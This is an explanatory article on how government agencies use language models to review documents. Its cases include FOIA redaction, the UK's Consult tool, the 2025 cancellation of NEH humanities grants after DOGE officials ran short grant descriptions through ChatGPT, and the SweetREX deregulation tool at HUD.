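# Government review of scholarly and legal documents by language models

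## What happens when an agency reviews documents with a language model?

Government officials read grant applications to see which ones meet a program's terms, search files for the pages that a records request covers, and group the letters that arrive when a ministry asks the public for its views. In the last few years, some agencies have given part of this reading to language models, which are computer programs trained on large amounts of text to write answers to written instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. In a document review, a script sends the model a document together with an instruction, called a prompt. The model returns a label, such as "yes" or "no", and often a short reason for it, called a rationale. The script repeats this for every document in the set.

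Public bodies have used language models to review consultation responses, US housing regulations and, in 2025, US humanities grants. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 of those grants.

### Why agencies want these tools

The pressure to review more documents with fewer staff is clearest in records offices. In fiscal year 2025, US agencies received 1,707,197 requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets people ask for federal records. That was 13.7% more than the year before, according to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. Agencies processed 1,635,055 requests, about 72,000 fewer than they received, though both totals were records. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS) monitors how agencies apply the law. According to its report, *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report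 for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 25 large agencies had 16% fewer full-time FOIA staff than a year earlier, and their backlogs were 27% larger. FOIA staff told the National Archives (2026) that they wanted better technology for automated review. In an early 2025 survey, 18.6% of responding agencies told OGIS that they used AI or machine learning on requests, though not necessarily language models.

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a language-model tool, Consult, to sort the responses by theme. In a review of the water industry, Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The UK government's sign-up page for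 departments, *Consult* (2026), now has a waiting list.

Human reviewers also often disagree with one another. DSIT's *Consult*, the transparency record that the UK's science ministry published for the tool, describes an early test in which two policy advisers sorted the same responses and agreed on the themes 62% of the time. They also made procedural slips, such as skipping an answer, on 29 of 1,200 responses. In a larger, later trial, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, even though both started from the tool's suggestions, which should have made their answers more alike. A fair test therefore has to compare a language model with real, inconsistent reviewers.

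### The steps of a review

A review starts with a criterion for sorting documents, which usually comes from a statute, an order or a policy. Somebody has to put it into words for the model, and the wording can leave out a good deal. For instance, US agencies may withhold records of their internal deliberations, but only if a record was written before the decision and contains opinion or advice. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tried a one-line prompt that mentioned neither condition: "Would the following be considered deliberative under FOIA exemption 5?" The model had to supply the legal test from its training. A longer version of the prompt explained both conditions and applied them in turn. With Consult, the software proposes a long list of themes, and the policy team running the consultation settles the criteria by adding, editing and deleting themes before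 the sorting begins.

Someone also chooses the corpus, the set of documents to review. This choice determines whose grants or records are at risk, though it can look like a technical question of which database table to export. For example, a review that covers only one administration's awards cannot flag any from another.

A grant application may run to dozens of pages, and an analyst or engineer decides whether to give the model the full text, an abstract, or one line from a spreadsheet. Consult splits inputs that are too long for a single prompt into batches. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) describes a tool for US government-funded research centers that runs a prompt on every passage of a document and exports the answers to Excel. Larooij and Graus used single sentences to make the task manageable, but they point out that real reviewers look at the surrounding document before deciding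 what to black out. In the humanities-grant case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) found that the model received only short project descriptions and that the two officials who directed the review never opened the applications.

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam for *From Values to Benchmarks* and found that engineers, product owners or policymakers might be involved in choosing the model, depending on the project. Many interviewees could not connect a published test score with what the model would do in their own work. Once someone has chosen a model, a script inserts each document into a template, sends it to the model, tries again if the connection fails, and checks that the answer has the required format. The model usually handles each document separately,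 so it does not compare borderline grants with one another as a human panel would.

The model gives the same "yes" to a document that barely meets the criterion and one that plainly does. Its rationale may not reliably show the difference, as Larooij and Graus warn that such explanations can be plausible without being correct.

An analyst gathers the answers in a spreadsheet, one row per document, and may merge them with lists from elsewhere. Unless someone keeps a column recording the source of each label, readers of the merged list can't tell whether a label came from a specialist who read the document or a model that received one line of it.

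An official then approves the list. How much this adds depends on what the official looks at. Consult's reviewers saw each response next to the themes the tool had assigned, and changed the themes with tick-boxes. Half of the checks took 19 seconds or less, but the responses were short. Those checked in ten to twenty seconds averaged 33 words. Nobody could check a label against a forty-page application that quickly, and an official who has only the label and the rationale can check little more than whether the two are consistent.

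Finally, the agency publishes a summary, withholds a page or sends a letter. The recipient of a letter may never learn that a model was involved.

### Three ways to sort the same grant

Agencies sorted documents by computer long before language models existed. To see how language models differ from those earlier methods, suppose an agency wants to find every grant on the history of immigration, and one invented grant description reads: "The project will transcribe and publish 3,000 letters by Italian stonecutters who settled in Barre, Vermont, after 1880."

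A keyword search looks for words on a list. If the list is "immigrant", "immigration" and "migration", the search misses the stonecutters, whose description contains none of those words, and finds a grant on the migration of manuscripts from monasteries to university libraries. Anyone can at least see the reason for both errors. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* indicates how much keyword searches can miss.

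That 2026 paper compares 48 text patterns with a language model on 1,000 documents. The patterns classified 52.7% of the documents correctly, and the model classified 95.0%. The patterns identified none of the confidential or medical documents, though the model identified only 68% of the medical ones. The developers had trained the model further for this task, so the result is stronger evidence against pattern matching than for a one-line prompt.

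A trained classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of past grants that specialists have labeled. It works out which words and phrases tend to go with each label, then scores new grants accordingly. Here "Italian" and "settled" might raise the score enough, provided the examples included similar projects. Producing the examples takes the most effort. *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (2026) describes the need for specific training data and a thorough training period. Classifiers can also perform worse on documents unlike their training examples. Larooij and Graus cite earlier work in which performance shifted when the training documents came from a different official's files or a different reviewer.

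A prompted language model needs no examples from the agency. Given the description and the question "Is this project about the history of immigration?", it would very probably answer "Yes" even though the description lacks the keyword, with a rationale such as "The letters document Italian immigrants in Vermont." The answer also depends on how the question is worded. If the prompt asks whether a project relates "at all" to immigration, the model is more likely to answer "yes" for a history of granite quarrying or a biography of someone whose parents came from abroad. Anyone can inspect a keyword list, but the only practical way to learn what a model counts as relevant is to test it on documents.

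### Counting the errors

Testing a model means comparing its labels with those of qualified people. For example, specialists might read 100 grants and find that 20 concern immigration history, and the model would then label the same 100 for comparison.

| | In the category | Not in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the grant | 16 | 8 |
| Model does not flag it | 4 | 72 |

The eight grants at the top right are false positives, which the model flagged even though they don't belong in the category. Recall is the share of the category's grants that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged grants that belong in the category, 16 of 24, or 67%. Specificity is the share of grants outside the category that the model does not flag, 72 of 80, or 90%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their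 sum (0.73 here). The share of correct labels, 88%, is less informative than it looks, because a program that never flagged anything would score 80%.

Precision also depends on how common the category is. If recall and specificity stay the same but only 20 of 1,000 grants belong to the category, the model finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 others, so precision drops to 14%.

Larooij and Graus report a comparison on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. Human annotators had marked 29% of the sentences as deliberative. The classifier figures come from earlier researchers.

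| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (BERT) | 71% | 73% |
| Small local model (Qwen3.5 9B), one-line prompt | 46% | 71% |
| Same model, with reasoning steps and five examples | 80% | 54% |
| Commercial model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), one-line prompt | 81% | 55% |

Given the same one-line prompt, one language model missed more than half of the deliberative sentences. The other found four fifths of them, but nearly half of the sentences it flagged were not deliberative. Neither model matched the classifier on both recall and precision with any prompt tested. The classifier probably had an advantage, because its training and test sentences could come from the same official's files. On the hardest batch of documents, its recall was 57%, compared with 75% and 83% for the two language models with the fuller prompt. Both language models are small or cheap, chosen because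 an agency might realistically run them, and stronger ones exist.

All these figures depend on the human labels being right. The Incubator for AI acknowledges that its own reviewers' labels are not guaranteed to be right, so it also measured how much the reviewers agreed with each other.

Which kind of error matters more depends on what the label is used for. Larooij and Graus put recall first, because failing to black out a sensitive passage can do more damage than suggesting too many redactions. A person waiting for the records might object that excessive redaction also does harm. When a flagged grant loses its funding, false positives do the harm, and high recall doesn't help the people whose grants were wrongly flagged.

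### Finding, recommending and deciding

An agency can use a model to find documents for people to read. Maiya's example is finding references to statutes in the US government's purchasing rules, to learn which parts the law requires. DSIT says that Consult similarly makes no decisions, and that analysts use its themes as a starting point for their own report.

A model can go further and recommend an outcome, such as "withhold" or "cancel", which an official then weighs against the file. A research aid can become a set of recommendations without any change to the model's output. For example, a model might list the purchasing rules that no statute requires. If someone then orders staff to delete every rule the law does not require, each entry on the list becomes a proposal to delete that rule.

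If a model's label settles the outcome, the model has in effect made the decision, no matter who signs it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum from the director of the US government's personnel office, Kupor (2026) calls the test "functional, not formal", because it depends on what actually supplied the justification for the decision. If officials approve a model's outputs without independently reviewing the underlying record, the output is still a principal basis for the decision. The same is true if an official's written reason for rejecting a candidate merely restates the model's. Kupor wrote this for hiring, but the reasoning applies easily to grants.

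The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision about a client as partly automated when a system gives the officer a summary, a score or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. This rule is easier to apply than the American test, which comes closer to what matters but requires evidence of how carefully the officer read.

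Even when an agency uses a model only to search for documents, the model's output can be final. If people read only the documents it flags, no one checks the rest, and a person who asked for records will not receive the ones it missed.

### What makes a review high-stakes

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete, sorts automated decisions into four levels, from little to very high impact. Its questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last, and whether the agency can reverse them. The US definition that Kupor quotes covers similar effects, including those on civil rights and access to housing, education, employment and critical government services. A review that can cause someone to lose money, a right or a legal protection therefore has higher stakes than one that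 groups comments for a report.

Some errors are harder to reverse than others. If Consult assigns the wrong theme to a response, one count is off by one and an analyst can correct it. An agency cannot take back a confidential page it has released. It can restore a cancelled grant, but a scholar who gave up a year's teaching to do the work may not get that year back. When an agency repeals a regulation, the people the regulation protected may receive no letter, and so have nothing to appeal.

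## How was ChatGPT used to cancel humanities grants in 2025?

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US government agency that pays for research, archives, museum projects, documentaries and teaching in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million in total. Two officials from outside the agency chose most of the grants to cancel, partly by entering short descriptions of the projects into ChatGPT.

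The spreadsheets, emails and testimony came out in a lawsuit brought by scholarly associations and grant holders. The fullest account is McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the May 2026 ruling that declared the cancellations unlawful. Some details appear only in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). The council, a federation of scholarly organizations, wrote it with the other plaintiffs to win the case, but nearly every line cites an exhibit or a page of testimony.

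### How NEH normally decides

Panels of experts read proposals for NEH grants, NEH staff make recommendations, and the National Council on the Humanities advises the agency's chair, who makes the decision. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the humanities. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

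NEH almost never terminated grants. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations in his roughly two decades at the agency, and in the examples he remembered, the grant holder had broken the terms. He knew of no grant terminated because a new administration disagreed with its topic.

Congress also directed NEH by law to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. Many NEH grants therefore touch on ethnicity, religion or sex, which made conflict likely once agencies had to stop funding diversity.

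### The orders, the staff ratings and the keyword list

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for "environmental justice", as far as the law allowed. In another order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". That order defined the term, but nobody defined DEI, and The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* describes the orders as vague on the point. Trump also set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in his executive office to cut spending. In February he told agency heads to review all their grants within 30 days, in consultation with DOGE.

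NEH's staff had already begun their own review. Brett Bobley, the chief information officer, asked them to go through every award since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" (not applicable) by its connection to the subjects in the orders. The staff sometimes read those subjects broadly too. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the rural Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination, the taking of Indigenous land and environmental justice. They rated a book project on Black women's experiences "medium" because it discussed white supremacy and discrimination.

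DOGE sent Justin Fox to NEH under a team leader, Nate Cavanaugh. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled humanities grants. They first met the agency's leaders on March 12. By then Fox had searched public descriptions of NEH grants for words on a list he labeled "Detection Codes". The list included "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "solidarity" and "melting pot", but not "white" or "heterosexual".

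Fox sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and he later agreed that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. The "craziest" included a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde and another ancient site in the Southwest, with Native American descendants as guides, and a book about HIV/AIDS activism in US prisons. Fox says he eventually discarded this list. The plaintiffs reply that he emailed the spreadsheet to himself on April 3, the day he finished sending the cancellations.

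Cavanaugh was already considering far more than DEI grants. On the day of the first meeting, he sent Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, a spreadsheet of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money was unspent and could, he wrote, "presumably be clawed back". Wolfson sent the DOGE officials the staff ratings the next day.

### The prompt

Fox had a set of grants that NEH employees had connected with the orders in their ratings. He then looked for more among the grants they had rated "N/A", and testified that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI" from them.

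For each grant, he gave ChatGPT the description from the NEH spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", in a final sentence that the court's opinion omits.

Fox seems to have added that last sentence as a correction after seeing some repetitive answers. But two of the answers McMahon quotes contain the banned phrases, so either the model didn't follow the instruction or those answers came from an earlier version of the prompt. ChatGPT also exceeded the length limit. Its reason for flagging a history of the plastics industry is nearly 180 characters long and ends with the hashtag "#DEI".

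The prompt did not define DEI. When a lawyer asked how the model understood the term, Fox answered, "I don't know." He also took no steps to ensure that the model's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race or sex.

The phrase "relate at all" was also a broader test than the one NEH's staff had used. The staff had looked for grants that promoted DEI, and the president's order referred to funding to "provide or advance" DEI programs, services or activities. A history of a massacre, for example, may relate to race without promoting any such program.

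ChatGPT received very little information about each project. *Exhibit 21* (2026), one of the spreadsheets filed in court, shows the kind of text it was given. For example, the Roswell Museum in New Mexico had a disaster-recovery grant to care for about 1,500 objects displaced by a flood in October 2024. The grant's description, only a few lines long, lists cleaning off dust, recording and rehousing the objects, digitizing the collection records, and supporting a collections intern.

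Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications or consult the papers from NEH's own reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he thought the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough enough.

### What ChatGPT answered

These are six of the grants that ChatGPT flagged as DEI. The wording for the High Point Museum comes from Granted AI's *Inside the DOGE-ChatGPT Fiasco*, a blog post from a company that sells services to grant applicants. The other reasons come from court documents.

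| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring the Van Ostrande-Radliff House, Albany's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A free scholarly edition of all surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitizing radio tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
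| An anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | It explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust |
| A heating and cooling system for the High Point Museum | Better conditions for the collection fit the goal of access for "diverse audiences" |
| Caring for the Roswell Museum's objects after the flood | It supports a collections intern |

The grants for the Albany house, the Roman laws and the concert tapes are false positives under any ordinary meaning of DEI. ChatGPT's reasons restate each project in approving terms and then treat culture or history as the same thing as diversity. In other cases, its answer seems to be based on a single word. A whaling museum wanted to build an "inclusive" exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton, and the answer repeated "inclusive" and said that this matched DEI principles. The answer for the Roswell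 grant focused on the intern rather than the flood.

The anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction is harder to classify, because the right answer depends on the definition of DEI, which Fox left out. He testified that he considered any grant about a particular minority group to be DEI, whether the group was defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. By that definition, "Yes" was correct, but someone who takes DEI to mean training courses and hiring preferences would call it an error. Reviewers can't measure a model's accuracy until they agree on a definition.

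ChatGPT could also give different answers about similar projects. McMahon compares two discussion programs about war. In one, veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature in separate forums. ChatGPT answered "No" for this program because it "focuses on veterans". It answered "Yes" for the other, which was about Chinese American veterans, because recognizing their contributions was in line with DEI. The answers seem to have differed because the second program focused on an ethnic group.

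The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) reported in a press statement that NEH's leaders had conceded that grants for heating and cooling, collections care after a disaster and preservation training had no connection to DEI. ChatGPT had linked a project to digitize flap books, old anatomy books with paper parts that readers lift, to DEI on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald testified that this mischaracterized the grant.

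The lawyers and the judge picked these examples from a sheet of more than a thousand rows because they were striking. The examples show that the method produced absurd answers and that nobody removed them, but not how often the method produced them.

### From the answers to the letters

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings in one spreadsheet. He marked "Yes" for DEI on every grant the staff had flagged, including those rated only "low" or "medium". The staff ratings were first impressions of risk, and there is no evidence that the agency's leaders had decided whether the flagged grants involved DEI.

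A column headed "DEI Rationale" gave the reason for each label. For the grants that staff had flagged, it read "NEH identified DEI involvement". For the others, ChatGPT's sentence was copied word for word without attribution. McDonald did not know where those sentences came from when he received the list. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

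McDonald said he supported DOGE's goal of bringing NEH into line with the president's orders, according to The Preamble, and NEH had been preparing to cancel the grants its own staff had flagged. His objection concerned the grants that staff had rated "N/A".

On March 31, Fox told McDonald in an email that "we're getting pressure from the top" and asked whether he was still on their side. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a "time pressure tactic". McDonald replied the next morning. He described the "N/A" projects as "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and warned that cancelling some of the important ones "would not reflect well on any of us", as TribLive reports. He wrote that DOGE should let funding continue wherever the rationale on the spreadsheet made clear that a project had no DEI component, but added that it was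 "your decision".

McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written the rationales, but he noticed that some of them did not support the labels beside them. This was the only time someone with relevant experience compared the two and said that they did not match. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

The team then turned to about 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged as DEI. Cavanaugh testified that the team treated these as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. One of these on the cancellation list would have funded educational programs by the National Catholic Center for Holocaust Education. McDonald testified that he considered that grant neither DEI nor a waste of money. Shortly after the cancellations, Wolfson texted him that DOGE had cut grants "having nothing to do with DEI", and McDonald replied with a thumbs-up.

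McDonald and Wolfson could ask for a few exceptions, but only for grants that concerned the American Revolution or whose loss would look bad. Cavanaugh confirmed that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep. A grant that ChatGPT had marked "Yes" therefore could not be spared, though a "No" gave little protection. The grants that survived were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. DOGE also kept a project to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an online encyclopedia of Virginia. At his deposition, McDonald could not say why that grant had survived when others that mentioned inclusiveness had not.

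Fox, who had been in government for about a month, sent the notices himself. He used a Microsoft email account to which he had gained administrative access, not an official NEH address. On April 3 he reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organizations had gone out that night. The letters ended with McDonald's typed signature, which someone at DOGE had added with McDonald's permission.

The letters all used nearly the same text. They said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it failed to comply with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. They also cited an executive order that did not mention NEH. They did not mention DEI or ChatGPT and gave no reason specific to any project. The director of the Albany restoration could not have learned from such a letter that the problem was a sentence about Dutch colonial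 culture, and so could not have pointed out the mistake.

Many recipients had already made plans that depended on the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. The cancellation came four weeks before her grant period began.

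### What the numbers count

Several figures from the case circulate in the press, often attached to the wrong thing.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Rows in the spreadsheet of descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants marked "Yes" for DEI after Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff flags |
| About 400 | Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged |
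| About 1,477 | Grants on the lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared (42, according to TribLive) |

The best-known figure, that 97% of active grants disappeared between April 1 and April 3, comes from the opening of the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The table gives the same share, 1,477 of 1,517 grants. The headline of Granted AI's post is wrong to credit AI with "killing" that 97%, because ChatGPT did not flag about 400 of the grants and NEH's staff flagged others.

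The total of 1,057 grants explicitly includes those that staff had flagged, according to the plaintiffs' statement, so ChatGPT must have answered "Yes" fewer than 1,057 times. Bastion Daily, for example, mistakenly reported that ChatGPT had flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals, which would be 91%. The mistake is understandable, because McMahon gives the figure directly after several of ChatGPT's strangest answers and says that DOGE identified the grants "in this manner".

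Neither the opinion nor the plaintiffs' statement gives the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes". Counting the answers in one column of the sheet would not be enough, because the quoted passages come from three different columns. Some rows may therefore hold more than one answer, or an answer in several parts.

It is also unclear exactly which grants went through the prompt. McMahon says that Fox used it on grants that staff had rated "N/A", and the plaintiffs say that all 1,162 had that rating. If so, the number of grants in which NEH's employees had found nothing to report was about three quarters of the total on the lists to cancel or keep. That is possible. The 1,057 grants marked as DEI and the roughly 400 without a flag add up to about 1,457, close to the 1,477 on the cancellation lists, so the totals are at least consistent. But 1,162 is surprisingly large for a group that McMahon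 describes as the remainder after the staff's review, and only a row-by-row comparison of the two spreadsheets could confirm that all of those grants were rated "N/A".

### The government's account

The government did not deny that it had cancelled grants because of a perceived link to DEI. It argued that the president's orders required this, and that an elected administration may set its own priorities, reward merit and reduce waste. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers said he had used it only to look at the descriptions and bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but the court rejected this claim based on his own emails.

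"Context" is hard to accept as a description of what ChatGPT added, because it had the same few lines as Fox and could add only general associations from its training. For a grant about Roman inscriptions, those associations led it away from the project's subject.

The government's claim that officials agreed with the results has better support. Fox defended several of them under oath. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black residents of a Louisiana town. ChatGPT had flagged the film because the event affected Black civil rights, and Fox agreed that it was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". McDonald said that it was not DEI. Fox also defended the label on a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labor, saying it concerned "marginalized female voices". He might well have flagged both films without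 ChatGPT, since they met his own broad test.

It is therefore hard to say how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT. The Albany house and the concert tapes did not meet Fox's test, so the model probably supplied the only reason for calling them DEI. But they might have been cancelled anyway, along with the 400 grants that nobody had flagged, since neither project concerned the American Revolution. An official who wanted to cancel nearly everything could have done so without a language model, but ChatGPT provided a written reason for each grant, in a form that looked like the product of a review.

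If ChatGPT's answers had been only an intermediate step, Fox should have disagreed with some of them. McMahon looked for a case in which Fox had read one of its reasons, decided it was wrong and left the grant alone, but neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name one.

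## Which other reviews have public bodies given to language models?

The officials who reviewed the humanities grants gave ChatGPT a few sentences of instructions. By May 2025, DOGE was running a far more elaborate review at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), with more than 8,000 words of prompts and a model that read each regulation together with the statutes it was based on. That spring, a DOGE engineer also used a language model to pick out contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). More recently, records offices have started using AI to propose what to black out before they release documents.

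### SweetREX and the housing regulations

Agencies write regulations to carry out laws passed by Congress. To repeal a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to them before issuing a final rule. DOGE's tool, SweetREX, was meant to speed up all of these steps, as well as the choice of what to repeal. It is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Sweet told colleagues that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to a Wired report excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*.

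Democracy Forward, a legal organization, obtained DOGE's slides and its instructions for reviewers through FOIA requests. The released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, explains how DOGE divided the work between the software and HUD's staff, but it doesn't contain the prompts. The government withheld the contents of a slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", citing the exemption for internal deliberations.

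The software processed the regulations one section at a time. For each section, it looked up the statutes that HUD had cited as its legal authority, downloaded them from the official online US Code, and gave them to the model with the section. The model therefore had much more information than ChatGPT had for the humanities grants.

It also had nine written criteria. DOGE drew them from an executive order on deregulation and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Four of the criteria are legal:

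- whether the regulation lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute;
- whether it raises serious constitutional concerns;
- whether Congress gave the agency its power without a clear guiding principle;
- whether it addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear permission from Congress.

Three more concern costs to private parties, harm to innovation or economic development, and burdens on business. The last two cover regulations that merely repeat the statute and regulations that treat people differently by race.

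Lawyers can argue for years about any one of the legal questions. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it was "just infeasible" for a language model to reach reasoned judgments under *Loper Bright*, because the ruling describes only vaguely how Congress can delegate authority to an agency. The questions about cost are difficult because DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes, which seldom include a regulation's cost or the number of people it helps. In another slide, DOGE promised a basic estimate of economic impact, with a more complex one to follow "in a month or so".

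To pass the first criterion, a regulation must stay within the limits of its statute, and to pass the eighth, it must add useful detail rather than only restate the statute. That is a reasonable standard, but a model that has nine possible faults to look for will tend to find one, especially when the cost criteria call for a "high-level policy" judgment and the model has no figures to base it on.

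### What HUD's staff could change

Staff received the results as spreadsheets with one row for each section. At HUD, Scott Langmack sent an email with a separate spreadsheet for each office (Langmack, 2025). One was for the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which Congress voted to abolish in 2008. Leftover rules like that office's are the best argument for such a tool, since finding them by hand is tedious and few people would miss them if they were repealed.

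Each row contained the model's "YES" or "NO" answer on whether a statute required the section, along with a rationale and a recommendation to keep the section, delete it or delete part of it. Wired described an earlier HUD spreadsheet that included a percentage for how "noncompliant" each regulation was, but it was unclear how the percentages were calculated.

Reviewers could write only in the yellow cells, because the system did not record changes anywhere else. They could not correct the model's "YES" or "NO" directly but could respond to it in one of three ways.

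| Model's answer: does a statute require it? | Reviewer's response | What happened to the section |
|---|---|---|
| No | Agree | Deleted, with no further policy review |
| No | Disagree | Kept, then checked for parts to delete |
| Yes | Agree | Kept, then checked for parts to delete |
| Yes | Disagree | Deleted |
| Either | Exclude | Left out of the process, for example because HUD was already revising it separately |

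DOGE called the proposed deletions "the default case" in the instructions, and a deletion stood unless someone objected. A reviewer had to write about three or four sentences to save a section, ideally explaining why it was essential, but only one sentence to delete a section that the model had recommended keeping. This gave anyone with hundreds of rows to get through a practical reason to agree with the deletions.

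The default also wrongly put the burden of proof on HUD employees. If the model incorrectly labeled a section as not required by any statute, an employee had to notice the mistake and explain the law in a spreadsheet cell. If nobody noticed, the mistake became HUD's draft position.

The software then drafted the public notices from the reviewers' explanations. In its first instructions, DOGE asked for an explanation only from reviewers who disagreed with a recommendation. In the later guide, reviewers were also asked to say when they agreed with a recommendation but not with the reason for it. This correction was useful because a bad reason could otherwise have ended up in a notice that HUD would have to defend in court.

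### What the attorneys were supposed to do

DOGE's slides describe HUD's policy staff as "in control every step of the way" and its legal teams as editing "as needed". Attorneys could review the spreadsheet before anyone submitted it. They would then upload it and receive a marked-up copy of the regulation with drafts of two notices, an ordinary proposal for public comment and a direct final rule, which is a quicker route for changes expected to draw no objections. The attorneys would edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.

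Attorneys had a definite role in the drafting but a weaker one in choosing what to delete. DOGE said it would go over the staff's changes with the staff and "at times" with attorneys, "when they are available". The spreadsheet had a column for marking legal review complete, but the software did not use it. A section could therefore go into a draft notice even if no lawyer had marked it as checked, and a lawyer would then have had to catch any problem while editing the draft.

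After the public commented on a proposal, the software would also use the model to group comments with similar arguments, and staff would select the ones they thought belonged in the final rule. DOGE claimed that the tools would save 93% of rulemaking time. The former Labor Department employee called its assumptions about comments "wildly incorrect". The slides assumed that staff could deal with more than 100,000 comments in hours, but at the Labor Department this often took weeks, even when the agency was in a hurry. If so, the tools could save more time than DOGE claimed, though the work is also harder to do than it thought.

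### The scale of the plan and its results

DOGE wanted to use the tool across the whole government. In *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, Thubron summarizes a presentation dated July 1, 2025, that The Washington Post obtained. It describes DOGE's plan to analyze about 200,000 federal regulations and delete about 100,000 of them. Agencies had until September 1 to draw up their lists, so DOGE estimated the number of deletions before most agencies could have reviewed anything.

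According to DOGE's own figures in the presentation, which was meant to promote the tool, HUD had already used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day. Whether that was too fast depends on how many people shared the work and how long the sections were. DOGE also credited the tool with writing "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders.

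Staff also appear to have less control in the Post's account than in the HUD slides. According to the Post, as quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, DOGE expected to identify the 100,000 regulations "mostly through the automated tool with some staff feedback". A White House spokesman said the work was at an early stage and that nobody had approved a single plan.

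One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made errors. In several places, the employee said, its output wrongly described the drafters of HUD's regulations as misunderstanding the law, because the model had misread complicated legal language. This is one anonymous person's account and gives no error rate. Such mistakes are hard to catch because a reviewer has to know the statute well to see that a confident legal explanation is wrong.

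It is unclear whether HUD repealed anything because of SweetREX. HUD does not list the tool in its public inventory of AI uses, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions about it. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that readers could not tell from them, or from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether a particular repeal had started with the tool.

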